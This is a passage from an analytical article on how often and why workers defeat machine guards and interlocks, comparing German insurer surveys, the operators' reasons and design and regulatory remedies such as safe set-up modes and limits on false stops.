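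This figure comes from respondents' estimates rather than a count of devices, and the estimates varied widely. For permanent defeating, the standard deviation was 14.5 percentage points, slightly more than the average. The estimates also differed by job, with inspectors putting the total at 38% and company safety specialists at 32%. Either group could be closer to the truth, because inspectors see many firms but only briefly, and specialists may not want to think badly of their own.

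Inspectors used the long questionnaire when they found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit or when staff pointed one out. It covers 202 cases and includes the operators' explanations, so it is the better source on why people defeat safeguards. It can't show how common the practice is because it leaves out machines with working safeguards.

### Why the later survey does not prove a fall

*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024 by DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, reports 839 responses to a questionnaire that took less than five minutes. The insurers distributed the questionnaire at trade fairs and seminars, in journals and through social media. Just under 70% of respondents were safety professionals.

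| | 2006 report | 2020 to 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Industries | metalworking | all, with some reported separately |
| What respondents estimated | share of protective devices | share of machines |
| Defeated permanently | 14.1% | 10% |
| Defeated temporarily | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Total | 36.8% | 27.2% |
| Total for wood and metal working | not reported | 39.6% |

The 2006 figure of 37% is for metalworking, while the later figure of 27% is an average across all industries. The chemical industry, at 22.4%, lowers that average. The closest comparison in the later survey is wood and metal working, where the figure was 39.6%, slightly higher than in 2006.

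That comparison doesn't show a rise either, because the first report's 37% is a share of protective devices, while the later survey's 39.6% is a share of machines with at least one defeated safeguard. If every machine had three protective devices, the later figure would mean that people had defeated anywhere from 13% of devices (one on each affected machine) to 39.6% (all three). The share of defeated devices in metalworking may therefore have fallen by more than half since 2004, or it may have risen a little. A DGUV press release about the first report mistakenly applied the 37% to machines.

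In the later survey, 57.3% of respondents believed that defeating safeguards had become less common over the previous ten years, while 18.5% believed it had become more common. Many of them work to prevent it, so they know the subject but also have a reason to see progress. A decline is plausible because rules and machine designs changed over those years, but the surveys can't confirm it or show how large it was.

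### Doors that people have to open

When asked which tasks most often lead people to defeat safeguards, 63.3% of the later respondents named finding and clearing faults, 52.1% named set-up and adjustment, and 51.1% named repair. All three require a person to see the machine up close or reach into it while parts of it move. DGUV points out that operators have an incentive to defeat the safeguard if the manufacturer provides no safe way to do this work.

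How often people defeat a safeguard also depends on its type. Among respondents, 45.4% said that people defeat movable guards frequently or permanently, compared with 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for light barriers and similar devices. These are shares of respondents, so they rank the types but don't measure the proportion of each type that is out of action.

In many of the 202 cases in the 2006 report, operators had no good alternative to defeating the safeguard. At 100 of the machines, the safeguard was out of action during automatic running, and 60 of these had no safe provision for the manual work that operators still had to do. At another 82 machines, the safeguard was out of action in special modes such as set-up, and 63 of these had no safe provision for the work. When inspectors asked operators what they gained, about a quarter mentioned faster work and about as many mentioned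 a better view of the process. In about 9% of cases, operators said the work could not be done otherwise.

HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, a study for Britain's workplace-safety regulator, found a similar pattern on computer-controlled machine tools. Workers commonly defeated interlocks while setting up, testing a new program, clearing metal chips and smoothing rough edges. They complained of poor visibility, and some thought the guards were there to protect the manufacturer from lawsuits. The researchers interviewed people at only a few small and medium-sized firms, so the study is better evidence of why workers defeat interlocks than of how often they do.

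Workers who defeat a safeguard for one task often leave it defeated afterward. Inspectors judged that someone could have quickly restored protection in 90% of the German cases, but in 69% nobody did so when the machine went back to automatic running. As with the altitude warnings at Guam, nothing forced anyone to undo the change. The next person to use the machine may not know that its guard no longer works.

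### Managers who know

Half of the later respondents (50.7%) said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard in their firm. Only 16.9% could rule it out. DGUV compares the two groups:

| | A superior knew | No superior knew |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a defeated safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with a permanently defeated safeguard | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents who know of an accident caused by defeating | 36.8% | 17.9% |

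DGUV treats a superior's knowledge of defeated safeguards as tolerance and the gap as evidence of managers' influence. Managers probably do have an influence, but the table can't establish it. The link may run the other way, because managers in a firm with many defeated machines have more chances to notice one. Firm size may also explain part of the gap. Respondents from firms with fewer than 50 employees estimated that 37.1% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 23.1% in large companies, and 59.1% of them said that a manager had known, compared with 45%.

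According to DGUV, the 18.6% of survey respondents who found defeating safeguards acceptable or sometimes tolerable all came from these small firms. But small firms supplied only 14% of all respondents, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or refer to a different group.

Pressure from management also appears in the 2006 cases. In nearly 60% of the answers, the firm tolerated defeating safeguards, and in 14% it expected operators to do so. These figures cover only firms where an inspector had already found a defeated safeguard. Manufacturers sometimes set the example. Of the later respondents, 21.3% had seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat a safeguard during commissioning or servicing.

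### A daily saving and a rare injury

Operators rate the danger lower than inspectors do. In *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), both groups rated the hazard in the same 202 cases from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). Inspectors averaged 4.23 and operators 2.53. The researchers conclude that operators underestimate the risk. Inspectors could also overestimate it, because they investigate accidents and rarely hear about uneventful days, but operators have little chance of learning the true risk from experience.

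Suppose that a working guard adds one minute to each intervention and the operator intervenes ten times a day. Over 220 working days, defeating the guard saves about 37 hours, worth roughly $1,500 at $40 an hour. If a death costs $13 million, the added risk of death outweighs that saving once it exceeds about 1 in 9,000 a year. At that risk, somebody who worked at the machine for 40 years would have about a 1 in 220 chance of being killed by it, so nearly everybody would see only the time saved. The firm also gains most of that time, while the worker suffers any injury.

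Insurers' statistics do not identify defeated safeguards as a cause of accidents, so the size of the risk is uncertain. The respondents in 2004 guessed that defeating was behind 25% of machine accidents, and DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) still cites an expert estimate of just over a quarter. Twenty-seven accidents had happened at the 202 machines, though not necessarily because of the defeated safeguard. Individual cases show more clearly how defeating a safeguard can lead to injury. SafeWork SA's *Dangers of bypassing safety devices* reports that a worker in South Australia broke several ribs when trapped by a computer-controlled machine with an overridden door interlock.

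### How much of this concerns false alarms

An interlock that stops a machine when someone opens the door has detected what it was designed to detect. The stop may be needless, but the alarm is not false, as with the lane warnings that drivers switch off. The operator needs a safe way to work with the door open, which changing a threshold would not provide.

The two German surveys don't show how often false alarms contribute to workers defeating safeguards, because none of their questions mention false alarms. In the closest question, from the 2006 questionnaire, respondents rated how strongly the safeguard interrupted their work, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly). The average was 1.98, below the 2.6 for restricted view, and it covers both necessary and needless interruptions. When respondents gave reasons for defeating safeguards in their own words, they most often cited saved time,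 convenience and pressure to perform. Misfiring devices were not among the leading answers.

The low figure for light barriers is indirect evidence that false stops are not a main reason for defeating safeguards. A light barrier or laser scanner can stop a machine for a harmless object, whereas a door switch mostly reacts to the door. If false stops were a main reason, workers should defeat the optical devices more often than door switches, but they defeat them much less often. SICK, which makes optical devices, argues in a comment on the 2006 report that operators leave them alone because they allow free access and rarely reduce output, though it has an interest in that explanation. Apfeld and colleagues note that such devices are also harder to defeat, so workers annoyed by false stops may have been unable to do much about them.

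Machine Design's *Defeat the Safety Interlock, Lose a Hand* (2014) lists "false switch actuation" and unreliable switches among the common excuses for bypassing a safety device, along with convenience and higher output. This list, from a trade magazine, doesn't show how common each excuse is.

There is even less direct evidence for robots. The 202 cases come only from stationary machines, which excludes mobile robots, and the later survey has no separate category for robots. The machines most likely to stop needlessly in ordinary use are collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence, and mobile robots that stop when a scanner detects something in their path. A mobile robot in a busy aisle may stop whenever someone crosses the edge of its zone. It is reasonable to expect staff to shrink the zone or make the robot less sensitive, but no published count shows how often they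 do. Inspectors might not notice these changes. Apfeld and colleagues warn that their sample probably favours visible changes over changes in software.

False alarms may also lead workers to defeat safeguards indirectly, through the work of clearing faults. The packing arm in the calibration example did 200 tasks a day and stopped needlessly about ten times. If it works inside a fence, somebody has to open the gate after each of those stops, which produces the ten daily interventions in the calculation above. The operator's easiest way to save time is then to defeat the gate's interlock, even though the interlock has never given a false alarm. Cutting the needless stops to one a day would remove nine-tenths of the time saved by defeating it. In the 2006 cases, operators cleared faults in the workflow themselves 94% of the time, although only 36% were trained to do so.

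### Safe modes for set-up and repair

The most direct remedy is to give operators a permitted way to do the task. DECKEL MAHO Pfronten, a German machine tool maker, says in the 2006 report that the operating modes in the standard for its machines did not cover everything its customers had to do. It therefore offered an extra mode for watching the process with the door open. Only trained staff with a key can select it. In this mode, the machine limits the speed of its axes and main drive and cannot change tools or pallets automatically.

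The company says it hardly ever finds defeated safeguards on machines with this mode, but it is describing its own product and gives no figures. It admits that the machine still moves by itself while the door is open, which is more dangerous than the standard modes, and that it can't stop customers from using the mode when they don't need it. It concluded from its risk assessment that the mode was still safer than a defeated interlock. That is plausible for customers who would otherwise have defeated the interlock, but not for those who would have kept the door shut.

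### Rating the incentive before anyone builds the machine

The insurers also developed a matrix for rating the incentive to defeat a safeguard. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) lists it along with an app for the same purpose. For each task on a machine, the assessor notes the operating mode and whether the task is possible in that mode with the safeguard working. The assessor then rates what the operator would gain without the safeguard, such as more speed, a better view, shorter walks or fewer interruptions. The incentive is strong if the safeguard makes the task impossible or much slower.

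A designer can do this on paper and then change the door, the window or the modes. But the ratings in the matrix apply to the safeguard as designed. A scanner expected to stop the machine twice a day may look harmless there, even if dust makes it stop the machine twenty times. The designer of a robot cell would have to add the expected number of needless stops to each task.

Under the 2013 edition of ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, the designer should check whether people will have a motive to defeat the interlock and remove that motive where possible, for example with another operating mode. The designer should make the interlock harder to defeat only if a motive remains. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), from a German body that represents safety interests in standard-setting, gives a similar order: prevent, obstruct, then detect, with a control system that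 recognizes implausible signals. It adds that few standards for particular types of machine specifically addressed the problem.

EU law makes manufacturers partly responsible. The Machinery Directive requires them to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. KANBrief argues that if a safeguard obstructs the work, it is foreseeable that workers will defeat it. The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the directive in January 2027 and keeps this duty. Guards must not be easy to bypass and must block the view of the process as little as possible. If a machine must run with a guard open, its mode selector must disable all other modes and allow dangerous movements only at reduced risk and while the operator holds a control. If that is not feasible, the manufacturer must protect the person's working area in another way. DECKEL MAHO's mode, in which the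 machine moves by itself, would need this alternative.

These duties address obstruction. The regulation sets no limit on how often a safeguard may stop a machine needlessly, and it does not require designers to set one. IEC 61511 does require this for process plants.

Designers may soon need such a limit for factory machines too. In the later survey, 72.4% of respondents said "intelligent safeguards", such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine part, would do most to prevent defeating, ahead of a clear commitment from management (66.9%). A camera system removes the door that operators have to open, and with it the main motive for defeating safeguards in both surveys. But it also replaces a simple switch with a detector that has a threshold, misses some people and stops for some shadows. A firm that buys one should ask for its false-stop rate in the dust, light and traffic of its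 own factory, and keep the solid guard wherever the machine can throw out parts.
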